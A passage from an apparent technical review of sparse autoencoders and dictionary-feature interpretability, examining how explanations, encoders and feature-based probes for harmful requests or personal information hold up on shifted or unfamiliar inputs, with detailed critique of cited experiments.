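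The improvement was much smaller on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. This test used only the hallucination prompts and an SAE with 131,072 features from *Llama Scope* (2024), a public collection. nComp went from 0.7892 to 0.7936 and added loss from 0.0652 to 0.0602. GAE still did better than the alternatives tested, and it took about 30 seconds, while fine-tuning the SAE took over five hours. But a change of 0.0044 in a removal score, without error bars, is very weak evidence that the explanations became more faithful.

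### Do the explanations get worse to begin with?

The main comparisons are all between methods on shifted inputs, so they can show that one dictionary outperforms another there, but not that the original dictionary performs worse there than on ordinary text. Lim and colleagues give its scores on ordinary text in an appendix. The table compares the nComp scores of three unadapted dictionaries on ordinary text and on shifted inputs.

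| Dictionary | Original text | Later web text | Financial filings | Hallucination prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | 1.011 | 1.017 | 1.025 | 0.737 |
| Pythia transcoder | 0.746 | 1.091 | 0.828 | 1.021 |
| Pythia SAE | 1.438 | 1.536 | 1.690 | 1.425 |

Only one of the nine shifted scores is clearly lower than the score on the original text, and the others are higher or about the same. The GPT-2 transcoder on financial filings fits the theory especially poorly. Its overlap with the active subspace fell from 73% to 25%, but nComp rose slightly, and nAOPC, a related score that averages over several numbers of removed features, rose from 0.840 to 0.975. The Pythia SAE's added loss also shows little damage. It was 0.0246 on ordinary text and between 0.0170 and 0.0252 on the new inputs.

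Scores on different datasets may well not be comparable, since some prompts depend on a few features more than others do. If so, the table can't show that the explanations improved under shift. But testing the theory's claim that they got worse requires the same kind of comparison.

In the appendix's results, GAE also raised the scores on ordinary text, which had not shifted. nComp went from 1.011 to 1.109 for the GPT-2 transcoder, from 0.746 to 0.820 for the Pythia transcoder and from 1.438 to 1.508 for the Pythia SAE. Lim and colleagues attribute this to small differences between any sample and the full corpus. A simpler explanation is that refitting a decoder to the data at hand raises these scores whether or not the data have shifted. If so, an improvement on shifted inputs does not measure how much harm the shift did.

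### Alignment is not faithfulness

The most direct test of the theory is to close the gap without refitting the dictionary. On hallucination prompts, rotating the GPT-2 transcoder reduced the gap from 7.63 to 0 by construction, but nComp fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting the rotated transcoder then increased the gap to 1.59 and raised nComp to 0.96. nComp was therefore lowest when the gap was 0, whereas it should have been highest if the gap controlled this measure of faithfulness.

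Lim and colleagues' explanation is that rotation disturbs the pairing between encoder and decoder. The encoder still decides when a feature is active, but the feature now adds something different to the reconstruction. An appendix to *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), a study of models trained on their own output, shows more generally why a subspace can't determine its features. Let W be a matrix whose columns are features at right angles to each other, and let Q be a rotation. Then (WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WWᵀ, so the rotated features reconstruct every activation just as the old ones did. But if an activation had strengths 1 and 0 on two features, turning both features by 45 degrees gives it strengths of about 0.7 on each, up to sign, so two features are active instead of one. A probe that reads a single feature might therefore lose information, even though a probe with access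 to all the strengths would not. The argument is for a linear autoencoder, and it doesn't imply that adapting a real SAE must rotate its features this way.

Rotation without a refit isn't always harmful. Lim and colleagues selected settings that skip the refit for all three kinds of input on the GPT-2 SAE, and nComp still rose, for instance from 1.134 to 1.303 on hallucination prompts. These settings used r = 512 out of 768 dimensions, so the rotation discarded much less of the dictionary than it did for the transcoder, where r = 32. The effect of aligning a dictionary therefore depends on details that the gap doesn't capture. A further proposition in the revised paper bounds how much the removal scores can change when the decoder changes, provided the same features remain the most important, but it doesn't predict whether the scores rise or fall.

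A high removal score (nComp) is also hard to interpret. nComp is the drop in the token's score after removing the top 32 features, divided by the drop after removing all of them. If the token scores 10 with every feature in place, 6 with none and 4 without the top 32, nComp is (10 − 4)/(10 − 6) = 1.5. A value above 1 means that the remaining features lower the token's score, and it isn't obvious that an explanation with nComp 1.7 is more faithful than one with 1.0. Both drops are also measured from the dictionary's reconstruction, not the original activation. The score therefore measures which features affect the output when the model uses the reconstruction, and these may not be the causes of the output in the unmodified model.

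Delisle and Tan found that in TopK SAEs for GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 features with the largest removal effects had no match in an SAE trained with another random seed. Many of these features jointly rebuild the dominant direction, and their other components cancel out. Removing one of them breaks the cancellation and harms the model's predictions, even if the feature has little to do with the content of the text. To test whether ranking features by removal effect finds useful ones, Delisle and Tan tried to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are" by editing up to five of the top 50 features. This never worked on GPT-2 or Pythia-1.4B. After they excluded features aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking, it worked 9.0% of the time on GPT-2 and 31.9% on Pythia-1.4B.

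Because of the same dominant direction, explained variance, the usual measure of reconstruction, can barely change when inputs shift. Suppose this direction holds 97% of the variance and the dictionary always reproduces it exactly. If the dictionary stops explaining half of the remaining 3% on new inputs, explained variance drops by only 1.5 percentage points. In Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

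### Do the features keep their meanings?

GAE leaves the encoder unchanged, so each feature is active on the same inputs, and at the same strength, as before. But the features' directions have changed, and a feature's effect on the model depends on its direction, so the old labels may no longer apply.

Refitting a feature's direction can fix the reconstruction and the feature's causal role but leave its label wrong, as the three-dimensional example from the start shows. There, a feature labeled "legal citations" was active on (2, 1, 2) because its direction overlapped with one the dictionary lacked, and it was inactive on (2, 1, 0). If half of the new inputs have the first activation and half the second, and we ignore the penalties in the refit, the feature has strength 1 exactly when the third entry is 2. The refit therefore gives it the direction (0, 0, 2), and reconstruction becomes perfect.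 Removing the feature now stops the model from refusing, so the feature also passes the causal test. But the inputs contain no legal citations, and anyone who relies on the label would wrongly conclude that the model refuses because of them.

Lim and colleagues present a case where the changed directions seem to help. On a prompt where GPT-2 predicts "American", they took the three features with the largest effect under GAE and measured how strongly each pushed the model toward nationalities rather than unrelated words. The total was −0.55 with the original decoder and +1.39 after adaptation. This example favors GAE because they selected the features for their effect under it. In the revised paper, they add a fairer test, choosing three features for each of three concepts using only the original dictionary and ordinary text. On new prompts, GAE raised the average push toward the right words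 from 1.31 to 1.39 for nationalities, from 1.68 to 1.72 for first names and from 1.18 to 1.27 for professions. The sign of a feature's effect stayed the same in 93–96% of cases.

This is good evidence that these features kept their roles and that GAE made them only slightly stronger. It is weaker evidence about features that react to the new inputs by mistake, because the features tested were selected for already working on concepts known in advance.

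### Longer texts

Inputs can differ from an SAE's training data just by being longer. In 2024, researchers took public SAEs for GPT-2 Small that had been trained on 128-token stretches of text and tested them on 1,024-token stretches from the same web collection. The SAEs behaved normally for the first 128 tokens. After that, L0, reconstruction error and added loss all rose steeply, particularly in the early layers, though the last layer stayed normal until about 200 tokens.

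In one test, GPT-2 had to fill in a missing noun after a passage of 20 sentences, and it got 41.9% right. When an SAE's reconstructions replaced the activations in an early layer, accuracy fell to about zero. In late layers, the model kept about two thirds of its original accuracy after the same replacement.

The failure probably occurs partly because GPT-2 adds a different learned vector to its activations at each position in the text, and the SAEs were never trained on positions after 128. This could explain most of the failure right after these vectors are added. The researchers doubted that it was the main cause in later layers, where activations are roughly ten times as long and the position vector is a small part of them. The average length of the activations barely changed with position, so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

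The SAEs in *Llama Scope* degraded much less on longer inputs. They were trained on 1,024-token sequences and tested on 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 was 55 instead of 50. The degradation may be smaller partly because Llama, unlike GPT-2, doesn't add position vectors to its activations. The test documents also differed from the training text in content, so length may not account for the whole 12%.

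Reconstruction error varies with a token's position even in texts of ordinary length. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports the error at each position. For SAEs on the residual stream, it is close to zero on the first tokens, rises quickly and then gradually levels off. For SAEs on MLP layers, it peaks around the tenth token and then declines slightly. A test of whether length increases error should therefore compare late tokens in long texts with late tokens in texts of the training length, not with an average that includes the low-error first tokens.

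This also limits what we can infer from older results. Gao and colleagues used 64 tokens of context, or about 50 words, in all their experiments, including those on GPT-4. Their finding that GPT-4's dictionary preserved 98.2% of the model's performance therefore applies to inputs of that length.

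## When familiar concepts appear in new combinations, does the dictionary or the encoder fail?

An input can also be new only in how it combines familiar concepts. For example, a dictionary may have learned directions for sarcasm and for medical advice from text in which the two never occurred together. Sarcastic medical advice then needs no new direction, so the encoder seems the likely source of any error, though the learned directions may also be wrong.

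### Three concepts in two dimensions

Sometimes neither the dictionary nor the encoder causes the failure, because the activation doesn't contain enough information to identify the concepts. Suppose activations have two entries, and concepts A, B and C have the directions (1, 0), (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, 0.87). The training data contains A with B and B with C, but never A with C. If A and C then appear together, each with strength 1, their directions add up to (0.5, 0.87), which is also the activation for B alone.

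A new input contains A and C, each at strength 1. Its activation is (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87), the same as the activation of B alone. The sparsest description of the input therefore uses only B, which the input doesn't contain. Knowing the true directions doesn't help, because the activation is the same whether the input contains A and C or only B.

Unequal strengths don't remove the ambiguity either. A at 0.9 and C at 0.4 give the same activation as A at 0.5 and B at 0.4. A penalty on total strength favors the second description, which is false, because its total is 0.9 rather than 1.3.

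More dimensions remove the ambiguity. If C had the direction (−0.5, 0.5, 0.71) and A and B had zero as their third entry, no mixture of A and B could equal a mixture of A and C. With at most two concepts active, four dimensions are enough to avoid the ambiguity for almost any dictionary, by the spark condition from sparse recovery theory. Language models have far more dimensions, though they may also have many more concepts active at once.

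### The amortization gap

Sparse coding runs a separate search for each input, while an SAE's encoder applies one set of learned templates to all of them, which statisticians call amortized inference. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, study the resulting amortization gap, the difference between the strengths an encoder computes and the best ones a search could find.

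New combinations can widen this gap. Suppose the three directions are now 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use a similar arrangement in their smallest example. Since strengths can't be negative, every activation (x, y) has only one description with at most two concepts. When A occurs with B, its strength is x + 0.58y. When A occurs with C, its strength is x − 0.58y. The encoder has only one template for A, so it can't compute both formulas.

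If the training data again has no inputs with both A and C, the template x + 0.58y is right on every training input. On inputs with B and C, its result is zero or less, which ReLU turns into zero. But on an input with A and C, it gives A's strength minus C's, so if both have strength 1, the encoder outputs zero for A. A search that uses the same three directions finds both concepts. The dictionary is therefore perfect, and the encoder fails because its template works only while A's usual partner is present.

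Linear probes can fail in the same way. In the version that Barin-Pacela and colleagues analyze, A's direction is twice as long, and the probe must detect whether A's strength exceeds 0.5, a threshold they imagine as relevant to safety. A probe that is perfect on the familiar pairs subtracts half of C's strength from A's. Their formula gives this probe 75% accuracy on the new pair when the directions are 120 degrees apart, and all of its errors are false negatives.

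A more powerful encoder doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer of 256 units to the encoder in their three-concept example, and it became almost perfect on the familiar pairs. But it mapped every input from the new pair onto combinations from the training data, which training had not penalized.

O'Neill and colleagues proved that an encoder with one linear step and one nonlinear step must have an amortization gap if the data can contain every combination of up to k concepts, where k is at least 2. This is a worst-case result, so the gap could still be small on the activations a model actually produces. They also measured the gap on artificial activations with 16 concepts in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. Given the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer recovered the concepts' strengths nearly 10% better than an ordinary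 encoder, and running a separate search for each input worked best. These tests used only familiar kinds of combinations.

### Withholding combinations

To test unfamiliar combinations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues built larger sets of artificial activations from random directions, with strengths between 0 and 1. In the training data, one concept occurs only with concepts from the first half of the list, while samples without it combine any of the others. In the test data, that concept occurs only with concepts from the second half. The training data therefore includes every concept and most pairs.

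The task is to tell whether the restricted concept's strength exceeds 0.5. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained the same simple classifier on each method's feature strengths for familiar combinations and tested it on the withheld ones. They also computed a recovery score by matching each feature with a true concept and averaging the correlations between the strengths in each pair. A perfect score is 1.

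Their main experiment varied the number of concepts from 50 to 10,000, with 10 active at a time. It compared four approaches:

- an "oracle", which knows the true directions and searches for the strengths on each input
- learned sparse coding, which uses the same search but has to learn the directions
- several types of SAE
- a linear probe trained with labels on the activations themselves

The oracle's accuracy on withheld combinations was about 97%, so the activations contained enough information to solve the task. The paper gives inconsistent scores for how well the oracle recovered the individual concepts, at least 0.95 in the results and at least 0.83 in the conclusion. Both are far above what the other methods achieved with 10,000 concepts.

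With up to 500 concepts, learned sparse coding reached an accuracy of 0.92 on withheld combinations, compared with 0.83 for the linear probe. With many more concepts it fell behind the probe, and its recovery score dropped to about 0.3 at 10,000. It did about equally badly on familiar and withheld combinations, so the new combinations didn't cause the decline. The SAEs did consistently worse on withheld combinations than on familiar ones, and their features gave the classifier no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size.

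The collapse of sparse coding may be due more to the amount of data than to the number of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used 5,000 training samples regardless of the number of concepts, so with 10,000 concepts and 10 active per sample, each concept appears only about five times. In a separate experiment with 100 concepts, the recovery score was about 0.5 when each concept appeared around 10 times and about 0.98 when it appeared around 100 times. They didn't repeat this experiment with thousands of concepts.

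Lack of data doesn't explain the SAEs' results with 100 concepts. Even with 100,000 samples, the TopK and ReLU SAEs still had recovery scores of around 0.35 to 0.45. The score of a JumpReLU SAE, which learns a separate threshold for each feature, fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1 as the number of samples grew.

At 10,000 concepts, the linear probes had an average recovery score below 0.1 across all concepts, yet the probe for the one tested concept still separated the two classes well. An auditor who checked only that task would not have known how poorly the other probes did.

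### Swapping the encoder

A bad SAE result could come from wrong directions in the dictionary, from an encoder that selects poorly among good directions, or from both. To separate these causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with the search used in sparse coding. They started the search from zero in one version and from the encoder's output in another.

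For most SAEs, all three ways of finding the strengths gave similarly poor recovery scores, about 0.15 to 0.4. Sparse coding with its own learned dictionary scored about 0.75 to 0.95 at sizes where learning worked. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore attribute the failure more to the dictionary than to the encoder, since even a good search can't find the right concepts if the dictionary's directions are wrong.

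The learned directions matched the true ones poorly. With 5,000 concepts, the average cosine similarity was only about 0.2 to 0.35 (a cosine of 0.25 is an angle of about 76 degrees). Correcting the lengths of the directions made no difference. The ReLU SAE activated about 120 features per input, of which about one was right. The TopK SAE activated the correct number, 10, but only 3% of its choices were right.

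The swap did help at some values of λ, though, where λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. The main tests fixed λ at 0.1. At about 0.5, the search raised the recovery score with 5,000 concepts from 0.25 to as much as 0.4. That is still far below the oracle's 0.95, so it doesn't overturn the conclusion.

The TopK SAE with 100 concepts is a clearer exception. Its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, but only about half of the features it activated were right. A search over its directions scored about 0.87 on withheld combinations. In the experiment that varied the amount of data, the same type of SAE using its own encoder scored at most about 0.45, even on familiar combinations. If these figures are comparable, the encoder was the main problem in this case.

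Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern more systematically in *Beyond SAEs*. They trained SAEs on a million artificial activations with 768 dimensions and about 60 active concepts each, then replaced the encoders with a search. The table shows the average similarity of the learned directions to the true ones, and the recovery scores before and after the swap.

| SAE | True concepts | Similarity of directions | Recovery with encoder | Recovery with search |
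|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

When the directions are nearly right, the encoder causes most of the remaining error and a search removes much of it, but a search helps little if the directions are wrong. SAEs don't always learn bad dictionaries, since the ReLU SAE learned excellent directions at 3,072 and 6,144 concepts. But Choi and colleagues drew all combinations at random and withheld none, so their results don't show how much a search helps on combinations that never occurred in training.

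### How the encoder can spoil the dictionary

A swap after training identifies which part limits the finished SAE, but not what went wrong during training, when the encoder and the dictionary depend on each other. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, point out that errors in the strengths distort the updates to the dictionary. If the encoder activates the wrong feature, training adjusts that feature's direction to fit an input on which it should have been inactive. The dictionary may then be wrong because of the encoder, and a better search after training can't correct it.

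Experiments by Choi and colleagues support this explanation. They replaced the encoder with a search throughout training. After each search, they recalculated the strengths of the chosen features without the sparsity penalty, which otherwise makes them too small. They also penalized features that were active together and pointed in similar directions. The method recovered almost all the concepts and their strengths in 16 artificial settings, with up to 12,288 concepts and very uneven frequencies.

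So dictionary learning doesn't have to fail at the sizes where Barin-Pacela and colleagues saw it fail. Choi and colleagues used a different method and 200 times as many samples, so we can't tell how much each contributed. On Pythia-160M, though, they tested the changes separately. Plain sparse coding left 9,767 of 12,288 features permanently inactive, and recalculating the strengths reduced that number to zero.

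Co-occurrences that can mislead an encoder can also distort the dictionary's directions if the SAE is too sparse. *Sparse but Wrong*, a 2025 paper on the effects of L0, shows that an SAE allowed too few active features mixes correlated concepts into one direction, even when their true directions are at right angles. The feature for one concept includes some of the other, with a positive sign if the two often occur together and a negative sign if they tend to exclude each other. The feature that combined "tree" and "sidewalk" had this problem, so its reconstruction was good until a tree appeared alone.

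### The case for simple encoders

One reason to keep a trained encoder is its speed. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, processed about 1.8 million tokens per second with an encoder, but only 13,000 with a search on the same kind of graphics card. The search was about 140 times slower, so anyone monitoring a deployed model would need a good reason to use it.

A more flexible method can also reconstruct activations better while finding the wrong concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested an SAE whose encoder uses matching pursuit, which adds one feature at a time to explain the remaining error. As the overlap between the true directions grew, this SAE explained more of the variance but recovered the true features less well. The simple encoders explained less of the variance instead, which was some sign that the problem had become harder. This is a good reason not to judge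 encoder swaps by reconstruction alone.

This is a weaker argument against searches in general, because this form of matching pursuit never revises a strength after setting it. Suppose two concepts have strengths 1 and 0.8, and the cosine between their directions is 0.5. Matching pursuit first assigns the stronger concept a strength of 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4, which includes part of the second concept's contribution. It then assigns the second concept only 0.6. The search that Barin-Pacela and colleagues use adjusts both strengths together, so it can correct this mistake.

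O'Neill and colleagues tested the related worry that powerful encoders find unnatural features. They trained three dictionaries on GPT-2 activations, had a language model describe 500 features from each, and scored how well the descriptions predicted where the features were active. The median score was about 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding, but 0.83 for an encoder with a hidden layer. So a stronger encoder doesn't necessarily make features harder to interpret. Sparse coding didn't improve on the SAE, but O'Neill and colleagues suspect they hadn't trained it well.

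### Tests on language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on activations from Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries of 16,384 features. For each of eight text datasets, they trained a classifier on all of a method's feature strengths to do a task such as identifying an occupation from a biography or the sentiment of a review. Average accuracy was 95.79% for learned sparse coding, 94.63% for a TopK SAE and 95.62% for a linear probe on the raw activations. Sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the probe on six.

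This test is in-distribution because the classifiers' training and test texts came from the same datasets, and no combination of concepts was missing from training. It shows that sparse coding is practical on a real model and keeps slightly more of the relevant information than this SAE does, but not that sparse coding handles new combinations better. The margin over the linear probe is only 0.17 percentage points, which matters little when the probe takes much less compute to train.

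Encoder swaps on real models have the same limitation. Mendoza-Smith compared encoders against a search on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, measuring how much of the models' predictive performance the reconstructions preserved. The search helped most with heavily compressed dictionaries of 16,384 features, in which each direction had only seven nonzero entries. On Llama, it raised the preserved share from 60.8% to 72.6%. With ordinary dictionaries of 240 or 816 features, it gained 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points. Those dictionaries have fewer features than the activations have dimensions, so their directions need not overlap much and a search has less interference to remove.

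Vafaii and colleagues likewise report that their encoder-free method beats the SAEs they tested at detecting concepts in Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of up to 524,000 features. This makes sparse coding look more scalable than it did in the artificial experiments, but they didn't withhold any combinations of concepts from training either.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts from natural text. Building one would be hard. Researchers could train a dictionary on French text and medical text but no French medical text. They would have to find and remove every instance of the combination, though, and they wouldn't know the true features to compare the result with. The language model would also have been trained on French medical text, and might have a separate direction for it. The dictionary could then fail because it lacked that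 direction rather than because it mishandled two familiar ones.

The closest test so far is in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026), which combines concepts in new ways in the text-prompt representations of Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator. The method fixes the concepts in advance and trains only a decoder, and the evidence is generated images that people inspect. The results suggest that a dictionary can support new combinations when someone supplies the right concepts, but an auditor looking for unknown behavior can't supply them.

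Even a dictionary and encoder that handle a new combination perfectly may not explain what the model does with it. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tests whether the effects of several features on a model's output add up to their joint effect. An SAE's decoder adds features together, but later layers can make them strengthen or cancel each other. Suppose a model refuses only when a request involves both a dangerous chemical and instructions for making it. Adding either feature alone to a harmless prompt has no effect, so their separate effects sum to zero, but adding both causes a refusal. To detect such interactions, the paper's method removes different subsets of each prompt's features and measures how the output changes. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, so researchers can test every subset only when they select a small number of features.

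## Do dictionary features still detect harmful requests and other concepts on unfamiliar inputs?

A company could catch harmful requests to its model with a few dictionary features that respond reliably to them, even if the dictionary reconstructs the model's activations badly. Researchers have tested how well features detect concepts on unfamiliar inputs, usually by comparing them with linear probes. The probes have done better more often, but in some studies the features did better.

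### Why a few features might do better than a linear probe

A linear probe uses labeled examples to learn a weight for every entry of the activation, often thousands in total. A sparse probe learns weights for only k SAE features, where k can be as small as 1. To pick the features, researchers typically compare each feature's average strength on examples with and without the concept, and keep the k with the largest differences.

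A probe with fewer inputs has fewer ways to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. Suppose a model's activations contain a harm feature and a question feature, each with strength 1 when present and 0 when absent. By accident, all the harmless training prompts are questions and none of the harmful ones are. A linear probe that computes harm minus question scores 1 on the harmful training prompts and −1 on the harmless ones. On new data, a harmful question scores 1 − 1 = 0 and a harmless instruction scores 0 − 0 = 0, so the probe can't tell them apart. A sparse probe that uses only the harm feature classifies both correctly.

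But the question feature separates the training prompts just as well. A sparse probe that used it would classify every harmful question as harmless and every harmless instruction as harmful, so it would do worse than the linear probe. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't protect against accidental patterns, but it helps if someone can read the features' labels and reject the question feature.

A sparse probe on SAE features could do better than a linear probe on the activation, even though the features are computed from the activation and the reconstruction error suggests that they contain less information. The lost information may be misleading. The encoder's thresholds also make the features a nonlinear function of the activation, so a simple classifier that reads features can draw distinctions that a linear probe can't.

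### DeepMind's test with harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of this idea on Gemma 2 9B IT, a chat model with nine billion parameters. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests because they thought SAEs might have an advantage on it. They counted a prompt as harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, even when the prompt tricked the model into complying.

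They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Both sets included disguised harmful requests, as well as prompts that quoted a harmful request but asked for something harmless, such as counting its words. The test set used different disguises.

They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The table shows the linear probe's scores on the original activations, and how much lower a linear probe scored on the SAE's reconstructions.

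| | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss when reading the original SAE's reconstruction | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss after fine-tuning the SAE on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Sparse probes also did worse. The best single feature couldn't fit the training prompts. A sparse probe with about 20 features fitted them and did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. On the shifted prompts it was clearly worse, while the linear probe stayed near-perfect. Smith and colleagues had predicted that sparse probes would do better than the linear probe there. Fine-tuning the SAE on conversations closed only about half the gap.

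The loss of 0.048 corresponds to a large increase in errors. On shifted prompts, the linear probe misranks about one pair in 1,000, while the probe on the reconstruction misranks about 49. The second probe uses all the active features together, so the loss can't come from selecting too few of them. Smith and colleagues interpret the loss as a sign that the SAE discards relevant information. Another possible explanation is that the reconstructions still contain the information, but a probe trained on reconstructions of familiar prompts learns a direction that works only for familiar prompts. Training a new probe on reconstructions of the shifted prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

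The SAE also helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. One of its features, for question marks, separated the two classes well because only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before comparing the SAE with the linear probe. Otherwise, the probe would presumably have learned these differences too and done worse on the shifted prompts.

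Because the linear probe was nearly perfect, the experiment could show that sparse probes generalize worse but could hardly have shown that they generalize better. When Smith and colleagues decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority, they cited both this experiment and other groups' negative results on probing, removing knowledge from models and steering them.

### Other concepts

In the largest of those studies, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on a front page or whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. They tested probes mainly on Gemma 2 9B, under four difficult conditions: few training examples, very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, wrong labels, and inputs that differed from the training data.

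For the first two conditions, they tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods would help. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Adding SAE probes did not improve average performance. Validation data are misleading when labels are wrong or inputs shift, so for those conditions they compared one SAE probe with a linear probe. They tested shifted inputs on eight tasks by translating the text, altering names or using harder versions of the examples. The linear probe usually did better there too.

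In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results for one abstract concept, whether the model has enough information to answer a question. They used 2,000 questions about short passages to search for this concept among the 131,000 features of an SAE for Gemma 2. The best single features classified about 80% of new questions of this kind correctly, compared with about 90% for a linear probe.

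They then tried other kinds of questions. Several features and the linear probe did well on equations, where a question is unanswerable if a variable has no value. The linear probe did badly on questions about a named person's age, which are unanswerable if the name is invented, while a few features did much better. The features did badly on yes-or-no questions. The linear probe's results also depended heavily on which questions it was trained on.

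When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found a feature for each one with an accuracy above 80%. Luck can't explain these scores, because the best of 131,000 random guessers would get only about 60% of the smallest dataset's 484 questions right. But the search on passages had often found different features. Heindrich and colleagues conclude that good features exist and that the usual search misses them. The evidence for good answerability features is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because a feature that is active on famous names would separate the questions about people almost perfectly without detecting whether an equation has a solution.

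### Where features did better

The clearest contrary result comes from *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), a joint study by Goodfire, an interpretability company, and its customer Rakuten, a Japanese technology group. Rakuten wanted to filter names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses out of messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons, the researchers could train their detectors only on synthetic messages, but these had to work on real messages in English and Japanese.

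Researchers ran each message through Llama 3.1 8B and trained classifiers to label which tokens contained personal information, using either the model's raw activations or SAE features. The SAE classifier, which Rakuten deployed, found more of the personal information in real messages than any classifier trained on raw activations, and its performance dropped less from synthetic to real data.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in showing that interpretability tools work in products, and outsiders can't repeat the test because the messages are private. The report does include results less favorable to SAEs, in which a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE classifier when a detector had to mark exactly the right tokens, and beat it when marking half of them was enough.

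The choice of classifier may also have favored the features. The main classifiers combined many decision trees, which test one input number at a time. This suits features, which may each stand for a concept, better than raw activations, whose individual entries usually mean little by themselves. However, the SAE classifier also beat attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token and aren't limited to testing one number at a time.

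Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, also report an advantage for features in detecting toxic text in five languages. They added up each feature's strength over all tokens of a text, recorded only whether the total exceeded 1, and trained a classifier on all the features. Classifiers trained on English scored 15–20% lower on Spanish, Russian and German than classifiers trained on those languages, so a good part of what they learned from English carried over.

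The comparison with raw activations is less convincing. The full set of features reached the highest scores, but its results varied more than those of raw activations, and on average it did worse than a small selection of the same features. The baseline also used only the last token of each text, while the SAE classifier used every token, and this difference can affect the comparison. In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, SAE probes that used only the last token beat the standard methods on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but the share fell to 8.7% when the raw activations were also combined across tokens in a good way.

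### Does a feature keep its meaning in another language?

Translation is a useful test because it changes the text completely while keeping the meaning nearly the same. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks was to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". An SAE feature for mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations. The researchers then translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The feature's label was correct for English but did not indicate this limit.

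*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) measured how common such failures are. Serbian can be written in the Latin or Cyrillic alphabet, and software can convert one to the other without changing a word. Karne put 300 sentences into English, Russian and Serbian in both alphabets, and recorded which SAE features of Gemma 3 27B were active at the end of each version.

Many features responded to meaning. On average, 39% of the features active on either an English sentence or its Russian paraphrase were active on both, compared with 13% for pairs of unrelated sentences. Karne then took features that were active in both languages and had labels describing content, such as "political leaders", and counted how often they were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

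| Layer | Reworded English | Serbian, Latin alphabet | Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The gap between English and Serbian is partly due to how the features were selected, because every feature had to be active on the English original. The comparison between the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets doesn't have this problem. The Cyrillic text has the same words and meaning as the Latin text, yet in layer 53 the features failed to activate on it about a third more often.

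Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of a language that the model saw most in training, and Cyrillic Serbian is probably the rarest of the forms tested. It may also be rare in the SAE's training text, and the experiment can't separate the two possible causes. Karne also notes that a more general feature may be active in place of the missing one, so the SAE hasn't necessarily lost the content.

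A feature might even reverse its meaning when the language changes. In a small, informal experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a researcher used a language model to translate 200 entries from a set of harmful requests into Japanese, Dutch and Spanish. The researcher then correlated each feature with whether Gemma refused. One feature was associated with refusal in English (standardized coefficient +0.98) but with compliance in Japanese (−0.79). Many other features that predicted refusal in English predicted it weakly or not at all in the other languages.

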